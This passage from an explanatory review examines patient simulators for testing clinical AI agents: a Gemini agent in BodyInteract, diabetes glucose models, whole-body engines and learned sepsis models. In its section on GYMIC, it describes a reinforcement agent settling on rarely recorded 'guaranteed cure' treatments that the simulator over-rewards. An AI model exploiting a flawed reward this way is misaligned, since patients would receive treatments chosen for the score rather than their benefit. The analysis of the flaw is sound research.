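Because Virtu-ALS is so biased towards existing practice, Liventsev and colleagues advise against basing treatment recommendations on simulators like it. They recommend using such simulators to compare learning algorithms, because the developers already know which strategy the algorithm should arrive at. That is a good use of the program, but it tests whether an algorithm can discover a protocol and doesn't show what the trained agent would do after breaking it.

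### Gemini in a virtual emergency department

In January 2026, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier published *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making*, in which an AI agent took the student's place in BodyInteract. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with no special medical training for the task. It managed each of four patients 60 times. One was a 30-year-old woman at home with low blood sugar. The others were emergency patients with pneumonia, a stroke and congestive heart failure.

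The agent saw the simulation through screenshots and could listen to recordings of the patient's lungs and view the frames of a scan. It chose from the same actions as a human user. A run ended in success if the agent stabilised the patient and made the required calls, in failure if it made a critical mistake, and in a timeout after 20 minutes.

The simulated clock also ran while Gemini was computing its next action, and the patient could get worse in that time. None of the three assumptions that Meincke and colleagues found in earlier tests applies here, since delay matters, the patient changes and tests take time. Computing time matters more than it would at a real bedside because the software compresses hours of illness into minutes. If 20 minutes stood for three hours, the illness would advance by a minute and a half during ten seconds of computing. Results therefore depend on the model's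 speed as well as its judgement, and a model that reasoned better but more slowly could do worse.

The blood-sugar case shows the simplest kind of treatment response. In one run, the agent measured a glucose level of 55 mg/dL (below 70 is low) and gave the woman a sugary drink. When a second measurement showed the level rising only slowly, the agent added glucose gel and then called for an ambulance.

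### A weak response to oxygen

In a pneumonia run that Meincke and colleagues picked at random, the agent used the patient's response to treatment to judge how ill he was. The patient was a 58-year-old man with three days of fever, cough and chest pain. His temperature was 39°C, his heart rate about 116 beats a minute, and his oxygen saturation 89% on room air. The agent started him on oxygen at four litres a minute through a tube under the nose.

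His saturation rose only to about 90%, and his heart beat faster. The agent inferred that much of the blood passing through his lungs was not picking up oxygen and that the illness was becoming more severe. It switched him to a mask that delivers a much higher concentration of oxygen. It then listened to his lungs and ordered a chest X-ray and blood tests, which pointed to severe pneumonia. After the agent gave antibiotics, fluids and drugs for fever and pain, his saturation reached 100% and his temperature fell to 37.5°C. His heart rate, which had peaked at about 136, stayed high, and the agent called a lung specialist.

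The simulator calculated the second reading after the oxygen had started, so the weak response was evidence about this patient. A fixed record would have repeated the first reading regardless of the oxygen, so it could not have provided that evidence.

The run is less clear evidence that the agent reasoned from the patient's response to oxygen. A reading of 90% justifies more oxygen whatever the earlier reading was, so an agent that looked only at the latest number might also have switched to the mask. The run description also omits the time between starting the oxygen and taking the second reading. If the agent checked too soon, the oxygen may not have had time to work. Researchers could test whether the agent uses the earlier reading by giving it two patients who both read 90% on the same oxygen, one up from 80% and the other up from 89%.

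The simulation ended successfully with the call to the specialist, while the patient's heart was still beating dangerously fast, so it can't show whether the antibiotic would have controlled the infection or what the agent would have done if the antibiotic had failed.

### Completed cases and correct diagnoses

BodyInteract supplied the results of 14,691 student sessions recorded on the same four cases between October 2024 and October 2025. An emergency physician also worked through each case once.

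| Cases | Completed, agent | Completed, students | Correct diagnosis, agent | Correct diagnosis, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood sugar | 100% | 94.9% | 97% | 91% |
| Pneumonia | 88.3% | 77.8% | 55% | 94% |
| All three emergency cases | 95.0% | 89.3% | 82.8% | 83.6% |

The last row understates the agent's lead in completing cases. The agent ran each case equally often, but 79% of the student sessions were on the stroke case, which students completed 94% of the time. They completed the heart failure case only 52% of the time. If each case counted equally, the students' average would be about 75%, roughly 20 points below the agent's. Meincke and colleagues get almost the same figure with a statistical adjustment.

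The agent and the students were nearly tied in diagnosis overall, but their results also differed widely by condition. On pneumonia, the agent was 39 points behind the students. On the stroke and heart failure cases together, the totals imply that it gave the correct diagnosis in 116 of 120 runs, or 97%, against about 82% for students.

For the pneumonia patient, the agent often chose "sepsis" from the four diagnoses on offer. It wrote that he had pneumonia but that sepsis fitted his condition better, which is defensible for a man with pneumonia, a racing heart and failing lungs. The physician and nearly all the students still chose pneumonia, so the agent may have misunderstood which diagnosis was expected, but it had not missed the infection. It treated him with oxygen, antibiotics and fluids, which suit both diagnoses.

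Such a dispute is more likely when the patient's condition changes. As the man got worse, the evidence for sepsis could grow, but the answer key stayed the same. An examiner could avoid this by asking separately for the cause of the illness and its current severity.

On the pneumonia case, the agent would have ranked far below the students in a test that ended at the diagnosis, but above them in one that scored only stabilisation. Its lead in stabilisation is less certain than the gap in diagnosis, because it was statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.018) but narrowly missed the usual threshold in an alternative one (p = 0.063).

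### Conversation and test costs

Across the emergency cases, the agent took 22% of the recommended dialogue actions, compared with 62% for students. The physician began the pneumonia case by talking to the patient, while the agent usually began with monitoring and didn't talk to him until it had started several treatments.

BodyInteract doesn't require these conversations for a case to count as complete, so the agent lost little by skipping them. With a real patient, it might have missed an allergy or a medicine he was already taking. The agent may have talked so little because the scoring and the running clock both favour acting quickly. Instructing it to talk more would have been one way to test this, but Meincke and colleagues did not do so.

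They also priced the tests with an insurer's fee schedule. The agent's tests cost an average of $608 per emergency run. On the two emergency cases the physician completed, the agent's tests cost $660 on average and the physician's cost $346. The prices are approximate, and the physician's figure comes from a single run of each case, but the agent was clearly less selective than this physician.

Meincke and colleagues also say the agent ordered fewer tests than students did. But they give no cost figure for students and state that they had only final outcomes for the student sessions, so this claim has little visible support.

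The agent chose fairly similar actions from run to run. On average, two runs of the same emergency case shared 69% to 76% of the distinct actions that appeared in either one. The order varied much more, and only 3% to 8% of runs began with the most common sequence of ten actions. When a patient's condition can change, the same treatments in a different order could lead to different findings, so a single run would be a poor guide to what the agent might do next time.

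### What the agent believed along the way

At intervals during each run, Meincke and colleagues asked the model to give a probability for each of the four possible diagnoses. They used a separate channel so that its answers would not influence its next actions. These probabilities roughly indicate the belief *b* in the decision model, although they may not reflect what led the AI model to act.

These probabilities changed most in the early steps. In the first two steps, 59% of actions changed the probability of the reference diagnosis by at least five percentage points, compared with 29% in steps six and seven. In the 67 runs with enough data both early and late in the run, the average change fell from 14.9 points to 6.2. The agent also became more certain, as the average *entropy* of its probabilities fell from 1.38 bits at the first report to 0.74 at the last. Entropy measures uncertainty,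 and is 2 bits when four diagnoses are equally likely and zero when one is certain.

Meincke and colleagues consider this consistent with an agent that orders the most valuable tests first. It is also consistent with an agent that forms an opinion early and then pays less attention to new results. Moreover, a test can change the agent's probability estimate without being valuable. For example, a test that raises the probability of pneumonia from 70% to 90% has no value for the choice of treatment if the agent would have given the same antibiotic anyway.

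In the pneumonia runs, by contrast, more evidence moved the agent away from the reference diagnosis. The average probability of pneumonia fell from 63.9% to 47.0%, while that of sepsis rose from 9.8% to 44.9%, apparently for the reason the agent gave when it chose sepsis.

Meincke and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their further conclusion that the agent's confidence is well *calibrated*, meaning that a diagnosis it considers 70% likely is right about 70% of the time. They sorted the agent's reports by the probability it gave to the true diagnosis, then checked how often that diagnosis was its first choice. The agent was correct every time it gave the true diagnosis a probability of 60% or more. This result was guaranteed, because the four probabilities add up to 100%, so any diagnosis above 50% must be the first choice.

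The table would make even a badly overconfident agent look almost perfectly calibrated. Suppose an agent always gives one diagnosis a probability of 90% but is right only half the time. When it is right, the true diagnosis has a probability of 90%, and the table records 100% accuracy at high confidence. When it is wrong, the true diagnosis has a low probability, and the table records 0% accuracy at low confidence.

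The proper check is to sort the reports by the probability the agent gave its first choice, since a doctor deciding whether to trust the agent doesn't know the true diagnosis. Meincke and colleagues suggest that doctors might defer to an agent when its confidence is high. Anyone acting on that suggestion would need to run this check first, preferably on open-ended diagnoses.

### How far the comparison with humans goes

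The agent was faster than the students in every comparison. On the pneumonia case, it took about seven minutes and they took just over ten. But the agent and the students used different controls. The agent could name a button, and a small program would find the right submenu and press it. It also began each run by going through all the menus to learn what was available. The students had to find each option with a mouse while the patient's condition changed.

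The physician's results show how much this matters. Despite decades of experience, the physician took about 12 minutes over the pneumonia patient, longer than the average student, and ran out of time on the heart failure case after spending most of it in the menus. This doesn't show that the students were better doctors, because in an emergency department the physician would have given instructions to a nurse. A fairer test would give human participants an assistant to operate the software, or make the agent use the mouse.

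Other features of the comparison favoured the students. The 2,175 pneumonia sessions came from only 640 users, so in many sessions the user had already met the patient, while nothing indicates that the agent carried anything over between runs. Meincke and colleagues also excluded sessions that students cancelled, some of which may have been going badly. On the other hand, some users may not have taken the exercise seriously, and instructors may have changed the time limit in some sessions.

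Most unsuccessful pneumonia runs, by both the agent and the students, ended because they reached the 20-minute limit. Critical mistakes ended only 27 of the student sessions. The completion rate therefore mostly measures whether someone can complete the required steps in time, and much less how well they avoid serious harm.

The test also used only four patients, all of them truly ill, and the agent saw them one at a time, whereas an emergency doctor has to divide attention among several. The 240 runs give a good idea of how often this agent would stabilise the same four patients again, but they can't establish how it would manage a patient whose pneumonia resists the first antibiotic, or one who arrives breathless but would recover without treatment.

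## Patients simulated with physiological equations

A simulator can calculate a patient's findings from equations that describe how the body works. The equations specify how fast each *state variable*, such as the amount of glucose in the blood, changes. A drug alters one or more of those rates. The simulator then converts the true values into readings, usually with some delay and error.

The best evidence on how well these simulations work comes from type 1 diabetes. People with the disease make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it as a drug. Too much can push their glucose dangerously low. Engineers used simulated patients to design automatic insulin controllers, then tried the controllers on real people.

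### A patient in two equations

The *minimal model* of glucose and insulin dates from 1979. In the form given by Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, it has two state variables, G and X:

dG/dt = −(S_G + X) · G + S_G · G_b + GIR/V

dX/dt = −p₂ · X + p₂ · S_I · (I − I_b)

Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes has a glucose of 250 mg/dl hours after a meal, above her target range of 70 to 180. The values below are illustrative.

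| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| G | Glucose in the blood | 250 mg/dl at the start |
| X | The effect insulin is having on glucose | 0 at the start |
| S_G | How fast glucose returns to baseline without extra insulin | 0.01 per minute |
| G_b | Baseline glucose | 120 mg/dl |
| I − I_b | Insulin in the blood above its baseline | 0 without a dose, 20 µU/ml with one |
| S_I | Insulin sensitivity, the effect of each extra unit of insulin | 0.0005 per minute per µU/ml |
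| p₂ | How fast the effect of insulin builds up and fades | 0.02 per minute |
| GIR/V | Glucose infused into a vein, divided by the volume it spreads through | 0 |

Without a dose, X stays at zero and her glucose drifts towards the baseline:

G(t) = 120 + 130 · e^(−0.01t)

Now suppose a dose raises her insulin by 20 µU/ml at once and holds it there. The effect of the insulin builds up gradually:

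X(t) = 0.01 · (1 − e^(−0.02t))

A computer can put these values of X into the first equation and work out G in small steps. The last row of the next table shows the same calculation for a patient half as sensitive to insulin.

| Patient | Minute 0 | Minute 20 | Minute 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dose | 250 | 226 | 191 |
| Dose | 250 | 219 | 154 |
| Dose, half the sensitivity | 250 | 223 | 171 |

An agent that requests her glucose at minute 60 gets 191 mg/dl if it did nothing and 154 mg/dl if it gave insulin. At minute 20 the difference is only 7 mg/dl, because X has reached just a third of its full strength. An agent that checked then, decided the insulin had failed and gave more could cause dangerously low glucose an hour or two later. Even the original dose is too much if it continues, because once X reaches 0.01, glucose keeps falling until 0.02 · G equals 1.2, at 60 mg/dl.

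### From blood glucose to a reading

People with diabetes often wear a sensor that measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which takes time to catch up with the blood. Dalla Man and colleagues describe the delay with another equation, where G_s is the glucose under the skin and T_s sets the length of the lag:

dG_s/dt = (G − G_s) / T_s

*Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* (Kovatchev, 2018) reports that the lag was between 4 and 10 minutes in most studies. With a T_s of 10 minutes, the sensor on the treated woman would show about 169 at minute 60, when her blood glucose is 154.

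The reading also contains error. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*, added errors that persist from one reading to the next, as real sensor errors do. They compared the simulated errors with data from 56 sensors worn by 28 patients. About 69% of the real errors and 67% of the simulated ones were no larger than 10 mg/dl.

This sensor error limits what an agent can learn from a treatment response. At minute 20, the ordinary patient and the less sensitive one differ by 4 mg/dl, too little for the sensor to distinguish them reliably. By minute 60 they differ by 17 mg/dl, so the agent can learn more by waiting. Taking several readings in quick succession helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because the readings are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

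### The UVA/Padova simulator

The universities of Virginia and Padova built a much fuller version of this patient. Their simulator follows a meal through the stomach and gut into the blood, and insulin from under the skin to the liver and the rest of the body. It also includes the glucose the liver makes and the glucose the kidneys remove when levels are high. The version Kovatchev and colleagues describe has 26 free parameters.

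Each virtual patient is one set of values for those parameters. The simulator has 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. A researcher chooses the patients, the meals, the sensor and the insulin pump, then connects the controller under test.

Researchers can also use simulated patients for experiments that would be too dangerous in a hospital. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated an insulin pump that jams at its maximum rate and empties its 300-unit reservoir into patients whose glucose had been steady at 110 mg/dl. A patient with very high insulin sensitivity reached 70 mg/dl after 37.5 minutes, while one with very low sensitivity took more than two hours. Alarm designers need the shorter time, which simulating only an average patient would not have shown.

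The virtual patients were based only indirectly on data from people with diabetes. *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016) reports that the model behind the 2008 version used data from 204 healthy people. Its developers had no reliable parameter distributions for people with diabetes, so they kept the variation seen in healthy adults and changed some of the averages. They then adjusted the adult values to create virtual adolescents and children. Kovatchev and colleagues checked the simulator against glucose records from real children with diabetes and report that it could reproduce them.

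### What the US regulator accepted

In January 2008 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of insulin controllers. Liventsev and colleagues incorrectly write that the United States has approved it as a replacement for clinical trials. Kovatchev and colleagues, who built the simulator, call simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". They consider it premature to claim FDA approval, since the agency had accepted the simulator only for certain preclinical experiments.

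That acceptance still changed how researchers developed controllers. In April 2008 the FDA authorised a human trial of a new controller based on simulated tests alone. Ten years later, Kovatchev wrote that nobody had since used animal experiments to design such control algorithms.

Some researchers still want animal testing before human trials. *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* argues that simulations need testing in living subjects first, because no set of scenarios can cover every disturbance a real device will meet. The FDA's decision in April 2008 shows that animal testing isn't a fixed legal requirement, but the concern about unforeseen disturbances is fair.

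The simulator's developers, Dalla Man and colleagues, state that the FDA accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions for a single meal only. A user could simulate several meals in a row, but the results wouldn't be realistic, because the virtual patients' sensitivity to insulin stays constant during the day, while a real person's changes. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that in both versions the same meal produces the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues, 2018) presents a later version that adds daily changes in insulin sensitivity.

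### How the controllers did in people

An early trial in the United States, Italy and France compared ordinary insulin dosing with a controller designed in the simulator. With the controller, nighttime episodes of low glucose fell from 23 to 5, and the share of the night patients spent in the target range rose from 64% to 78%.

However, patients in trials of automatic controllers had low glucose much more often than the virtual patients in the simulator's 2008 version, according to Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*. This is a serious fault in a tool for testing insulin safety, and it was discovered only because people went on to use the controllers.

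Dalla Man and colleagues suspected that the model misdescribed insulin at low glucose levels, where its effect paradoxically grows. They multiplied the insulin effect X by

1 + r₁ · risk

where *risk* is zero at or above the patient's baseline glucose and increases as glucose falls, down to a floor of 60 mg/dl. The parameter r₁ sets how much this matters.

Dalla Man and colleagues tested the idea on 32 people with type 1 diabetes, after researchers had deliberately lowered their glucose to 50 mg/dl. They fitted a minimal model with the new term to the readings above 60 and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were too low, as they had expected, because the minimal model leaves out the hormones that the body releases to raise low glucose. But an error in the expected direction is only weak support for the model. Liventsev and colleagues cite the test on these 32 people as the validation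 of the whole simulator, although it covered only this part.

Visentin and colleagues provided stronger evidence in 2014 by comparing 96 glucose curves from 24 people, each of whom ate a dinner and a breakfast on two occasions, with the curves of 100 virtual adults. The revised simulator matched how often low glucose occurred and gave similar results on other common measures. This shows that the virtual patients resemble the real ones as a group, but not that the simulator can predict one person's response. If two people swapped insulin sensitivities overnight, the group would look the same the next day, but a prediction for either of them could be badly wrong.

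Longer trials followed, including *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019), which assigned 112 people to an automatic controller and 56 to a pump and sensor without one. Time in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the controller, a gain of more than two hours a day, and stayed at 59% without it.

The simulator was only partly responsible for that result. The Virginia group's earlier portable system had already been tested in 20 clinical trials with more than 300 patients, so its designers had learned a great deal from real people as well as simulated ones.

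A controller can also succeed when the patient model is inaccurate, because it gets a new reading every few minutes and can give more insulin if glucose is higher than the model predicted. An agent that decides once whether to send a breathless patient home has no chance to correct itself this way, so the same error in a simulator could mislead its developers much more. The insulin trials are therefore good evidence for using equations to test treatment that an agent can adjust often, but weaker evidence for using them to test single decisions that are hard to reverse.

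The trials also provide little evidence about controllers that did badly in simulation, because those are seldom tested in people. A comparison by Kovatchev and colleagues hints at the risk of rejecting a good design. They tested two kinds of controller on a virtual patient, a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which reacts to glucose after it has changed, and one that predicts glucose. The PID controller tended to give too much insulin and cause low glucose a few hours after a meal, as researchers had also seen in people. The team cautioned that different settings might have done better. Medtronic's 670G, the first commercial system of this kind to win FDA approval, later used a PID controller that also accounts for insulin already in the body.

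### Training agents in simglucose

The official simulator runs in Matlab, and its proprietary version restricts where a researcher can put a control algorithm. Many AI researchers instead use *simglucose*, a free Python version with 30 virtual patients. It lets an agent learn by reinforcement, trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that follow. Liventsev and colleagues explain that simglucose takes its equations from UVA/Padova and adds a reward based on a risk index, which gets worse when glucose is too high or too low.

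Researchers have used patients simulated with physiological equations to train and test insulin controllers under fairly realistic conditions. For example, *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* used ten virtual adults and ten virtual children, with models of a commercial pump and sensor that included the devices' errors.

Simglucose reproduces the 2008 simulator, so it lacks the later correction for low glucose. An agent that learns from its virtual patients may learn to give more insulin than is safe for real ones. Researchers also often run Simglucose through several meals a day, although the FDA accepted the simulator for only a single meal.

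An agent in simglucose has a much narrower job than the clinical agents in earlier sections. It starts with the diagnosis, receives readings without requesting them, and decides only how much insulin to give. Good results are evidence about dosing, but they don't measure how well an agent chooses questions and tests.

### Whole-body engines

BioGears, Pulse and HumMod apply the same method to the whole body. BioGears began with US Army funding, and Pulse developed from its code. Both are open-source programs that treat the circulation and the lungs as connected circuits, in which a difference in pressure drives flow against resistance. Blood loss, for example, lowers the pressure that fills the heart, so the heart pumps less with each beat, and a simulated reflex makes it beat faster. A user can start a haemorrhage, an asthma attack or a collapsed lung, give fluids, oxygen or drugs, and watch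 the vital signs respond.

HumMod, from the University of Mississippi, has thousands of variables and focuses more on slower processes, such as how the kidneys and hormones control salt and water. Liventsev and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it predicts what a treatment will do, such as how the heart drug digoxin will affect blood pressure, but doesn't score whether the result is good for the patient. A researcher who wanted to test an agent on it would have to add a score, and deciding what to reward is difficult because the same outcome, such as survival, may be good after a cardiac arrest but poor after a sprained ankle.

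The developers of BioGears and Pulse validate them largely one effect at a time. They might compare the simulated heart rate after a given blood loss with published measurements, or ask clinicians whether the response looks right. This is a sensible way to find errors, but an agent will often treat a simulated patient whose combination of conditions and treatments nobody has checked. The simulation may be inaccurate for a patient with pneumonia, heart failure and two new drugs, even if it models each of these accurately alone.

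Physiology engines such as Pulse, BioGears and HumMod seem well suited to testing language-model agents. The agent could write an order, a small program could pass it to the engine, and the engine could calculate the patient's next monitor readings. Published results from such experiments are hard to find, and there are no established scores for language-model agents on any of these three engines. *Organ-Agents* (Chang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses language models instead of equations to simulate the patient's physiology.

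### Causes without complaints

With equations, a researcher can trace every finding to its cause. If the woman's glucose falls to 60 mg/dl, the researcher can check the log for how much insulin she had, how sensitive she was to it and when its effect peaked. The researcher can then return to minute 0, keep the random errors the same, halve the dose and run the simulation again. This gives a counterfactual finding, which is what would have been seen under a different treatment. No hospital record contains one for the same patient at the same moment. Its accuracy still depends on the equations, as the missing episodes of low glucose showed.

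Symptoms are much harder to get from equations. The minimal model can calculate that her glucose is 55 mg/dl, but it has no variable for feeling shaky or confused. A developer could have a language model play the woman and describe her symptoms from the calculated state, but would have to decide when the symptoms begin. Kovatchev notes that intensive insulin treatment can dull the warning signs of low glucose, so a simulated patient who always feels shaky at 55 would be unlike some of the people at greatest risk. The developer would also have to supply her history, since the equations don't include whether she skipped lunch or took a friend's tablets.

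Diagnosis is harder still to test. Everyone in the UVA/Padova simulator has type 1 diabetes. A real patient's glucose might be high because of an infection, steroids or a blocked pump, and an agent would have to work out which. A simulator can test this only if someone has written equations for each cause and made the causes look alike at first. Whole-body engines cover more conditions, but a disease nobody has modelled still can't be the correct diagnosis, however well it fits the findings.

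Rare diseases are the hardest to simulate this way, because there are few patients from whom to estimate the parameters. Unusual patients with common diseases can also be left out. The 2013 version of UVA/Padova discards virtual patients whose combination of parameters falls outside the most typical 95%. Dalla Man and colleagues had good reason to do this, since random draws can produce impossible patients. But some real people also fall outside that range, and an agent tested only on the remaining virtual patients would never treat anyone like them.

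## Patients simulated with models learned from hospital records

Intensive care units record each patient's vital signs, blood tests and drug doses for days at a time. A neural network trained on records from thousands of stays can learn how patients tend to change after a treatment, without anyone writing equations for those changes. The records also include people who have several illnesses and take many drugs, a combination that equation-based simulators seldom cover.

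Sepsis is a common test case. It lowers blood pressure, and doctors respond with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs without enough blood, and too much fluid can fill the lungs. Doctors adjust both treatments every few hours, and each adjustment gives the network another example of a patient's state, a treatment and what happened next.

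### From one prediction to a whole course

Researchers divide each stay into steps, often four hours long. The network receives the patient's measurements and treatment at one step and predicts the measurements at the next. Training reduces the difference between its predictions and the recorded values.

To simulate a new course, researchers supply a real patient's starting measurements s₀ and let an agent choose the treatments. The patient model then takes its own predictions as input (a hat marks a prediction):

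ŝ₁ = f(s₀, a₀)

ŝ₂ = f(ŝ₁, a₁)

ŝ₃ = f(ŝ₂, a₂)

A replayed admission uses real measurements at every stage, but one simulated by a learned model uses none after the start, so an error in ŝ₁ can affect every later state. If the model adds half a point too much to the pneumonia patient's oxygen saturation at each four-hour step, the total error depends on how much of the existing error carries over from one step to the next.

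| Share of the error carried over | After 4 hours | After 24 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 points | 1.8 points | 2.3 points |
| 100% | 0.5 points | 3.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 110% | 0.5 points | 3.9 points | 10.7 points |

If her true saturation is 90%, the model in the middle row shows 96% after two days, and an agent might reasonably stop her oxygen. The model in the last row shows 100.7%, which is impossible. All three models have the same error after one step, so they would score the same on a test of single-step accuracy.

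### GYMIC

*Sepsis World Model* (Kiani, Wang and Xu, 2019) describes a sepsis simulator that Liventsev and colleagues call GYMIC. The simulated patient has 46 state variables, and the agent chooses among 25 treatments, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. Three separate networks predict the patient's next state, whether the stay ends, and whether the patient leaves alive.

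A network that predicts a single next state can be inaccurate when similar patients have different outcomes. If half of them rise to an oxygen saturation of 96% and half fall to 84%, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 90%, which none of them had. Kiani and colleagues therefore also tried a network that predicts several possible outcomes with their probabilities and draws one at random.

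When the networks received the true measurements from the previous ten steps, errors did not build up, because the correct value replaced each prediction at the next step. In the next test, the networks received the doctors' recorded treatments but only their own earlier predictions of the measurements. The plain network produced smooth curves that missed the real ups and downs. The random version's curves looked more like a real patient's, and its averages over the whole stay were closer to the truth. Those averages are a lenient test, since a simulated patient could collapse on the wrong day and still match them.

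Kiani and colleagues trained agents in the simulator under three reward schemes. With 15 points for survival and −15 for death, the agent gave nearly every patient the same treatment, and the simulated stays were very short. The second scheme raised the survival reward and death penalty to 1,000 points and penalized strong doses. This made the agent cautious, but its treatments were no more varied. The last scheme went back to 15 points and added smaller rewards at each step, based on blood lactate and on the *SOFA score*, which measures how badly the organs are failing. The agent's treatments then looked more like the doctors', but the stays remained very short.

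The network that determines when each stay ends was 97% accurate on the records. High accuracy is easy to reach here because most steps aren't the last. In a stay of 20 steps, a network that never predicted an ending would be right 95% of the time.

### Guaranteed cures

Kiani and colleagues suspected that the simulator had overfitted to a small set of treatments with good outcomes. Liventsev and colleagues say more definitely that some treatments occurred only a few times in the data, always in patients who recovered, and so became "silver bullets" that guaranteed survival in the simulator. Neither paper reports how often these treatments occurred, so this explanation is still only a good guess.

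Chance alone would give many rarely used treatments a perfect survival record. Suppose 70% of patients survive whatever they receive, and 100 combinations of patient type and dose appear three times each in the records. The chance that all three patients survive is 0.7³, or 34%, so about 34 of the 100 combinations would have a perfect record. An agent rewarded for survival will tend to settle on one of these combinations, and a more thorough search makes that more likely.

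Penalising the agent for strong doses is a crude remedy, because some patients need them. It would be more direct to penalise any treatment that the records barely cover.

Liventsev and colleagues proposed a different design, GraphSim, which treats each recorded stay as a chain of states joined by treatments. It merges states from different patients when their measurements are similar enough. A simulated patient who reaches a merged state can then follow any of the recorded stays that pass through it, with probabilities that depend on how far the agent's doses are from the recorded ones.

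Every state in GraphSim is a real patient state or an average of several, so the simulator should rarely show impossible measurements. But if it merged states from a patient with pneumonia and a patient with heart failure because their measurements were similar, a simulated patient could start with one disease and continue with the other. GraphSim could also have GYMIC's problem, because a state that only survivors passed through can lead only to survival. Liventsev and colleagues call GraphSim the most accurate of the six simulators they compare, but they conclude this by ruling out the other five and report no measurement of its accuracy.

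### Sicker patients receive more of the drug

More data would reduce random errors but wouldn't remove *confounding by indication*, which arises because doctors choose a treatment based on how ill the patient is. In this invented example, 400 patients receive a high or a low dose of a life-saving drug.

| Patients | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 64 of 160 died (40%) | 20 of 40 died (50%) |
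| Less ill | 2 of 40 died (5%) | 16 of 160 died (10%) |
| All | 66 of 200 died (33%) | 36 of 200 died (18%) |

The high dose lowers the death rate in both groups. It looks harmful in the last row only because doctors gave it mostly to the severely ill.

A patient model can learn the drug's benefit if its data include how ill each patient was. Without that information, it will learn the association in the last row, and an agent trained on the model will withhold a useful drug. Hospital records include some of this information, such as lactate and blood pressure, but perhaps not the mottled skin or confused answer that made the doctor raise the dose.

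The opposite bias can make an aggressive treatment look like a cure if doctors reserve it for patients they expect to survive. Some of GYMIC's guaranteed cures may have come from this kind of selection as well as from chance.

The last row is correct as a forecast under usual care. If all we know about a patient is that her doctors chose the high dose, her risk of death is 33%. An agent needs to know something else, which is what would happen if it changed the dose. Half of these patients are severely ill, so if everyone received the high dose, the death rate would be

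(40% + 5%) / 2 = 22.5%

and if everyone received the low dose, it would be 30%. The forecast makes the high dose look 15 points worse, although giving it to everyone would save 7.5 points compared with giving everyone the low dose. Researchers can check the forecast against held-out records. They can't check the counterfactual finding for any one patient in the same way, because no patient received both doses.

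### SepsisAgent and its simulated patients

In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (May 2026), Wu, Yan and colleagues connected a language model to a learned patient model. Their system, SepsisAgent, proposes up to three treatments at a time, receives the patient's predicted state four hours after each one, and then prescribes or requests more predictions.

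The patient model was trained on 20,092 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV, each described by 42 variables in four-hour steps. The agent chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. As with the insulin agents in simglucose, the experiment tests little besides dosing, and the agent can't give antibiotics.

The patient model's single-step predictions had an average error of 0.316 on a normalised scale. It is hard to say how good this is, because Wu and colleagues compare four network designs but don't include the simplest forecast, that nothing changes. The model also predicts death within 90 days with an AUC of 0.804, which means that if you pair a patient who died with one who survived, it gives the patient who died the higher risk about 80% of the time. Neither figure measures how far a simulated course drifts over two days.

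One published run of the trained agent suggests that individual predictions can be erratic. The patient was a 76-year-old man whose oxygen saturation was only 91% on pure oxygen. The agent queried the predicted effects of three fluid doses, all without vasopressors.

| Fluid dose | Lactate (mmol/L) | Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | Urine in 4 hours (mL) | Platelets (thousand/µL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
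| At admission | 2.6 | 70 | 600 | 151 |
| Low | 2.3 | 70 | 56 | 59 |
| Medium | 2.8 | 81 | 1,719 | 220 |
| Very high | 1.3 | 83 | 679 | 181 |

Urine output jumps thirtyfold between a low and a medium dose and then falls by more than half at a very high one, which is hard to explain. Wu and colleagues write that the simulator returns its average prediction, but these numbers look more like random draws. If they are, the low lactate after the very high dose may also be due to chance.

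The agent chose the very high dose, citing the lactate and the blood pressure. It didn't mention the risk of fluid building up in the lungs of a man already short of oxygen. The simulator's next report gave the liver enzyme AST as −10.7 units per litre, although a concentration can't be negative.

### Scores for treatment that nobody gave

Wu and colleagues couldn't try SepsisAgent on patients, so they used *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates an agent's performance from the outcomes of patients whom doctors treated. It gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the agent would have.

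Suppose doctors gave a high dose to 20% of patients in a certain state, and the agent would always give it. Each patient who received the high dose gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and the others get zero. For a stay with several decisions, the weights multiply:

ρ = product over all decisions of (agent's probability of the doctor's choice / doctors' probability of that choice)

In *weighted importance sampling* (WIS), the agent's score is the weighted average of the patients' total rewards G:

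WIS = Σ ρG / Σ ρ

This average may depend on few patients. Stays in this dataset average about 12 steps. If an agent chooses a single treatment at each step and doctors make the same choice half the time, only one patient in 4,096 matches the agent at all 12 steps, and Wu and colleagues tested on only 725 stays. More patients count if the agent gives some probability to every treatment, but a handful can still receive the heaviest weights.

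They therefore report two other estimates. *WPDIS* applies the weights decision by decision instead of to the whole stay. The *doubly robust* estimate (DR) combines the weights with a model that predicts the reward of each treatment, so it depends partly on that model's accuracy.

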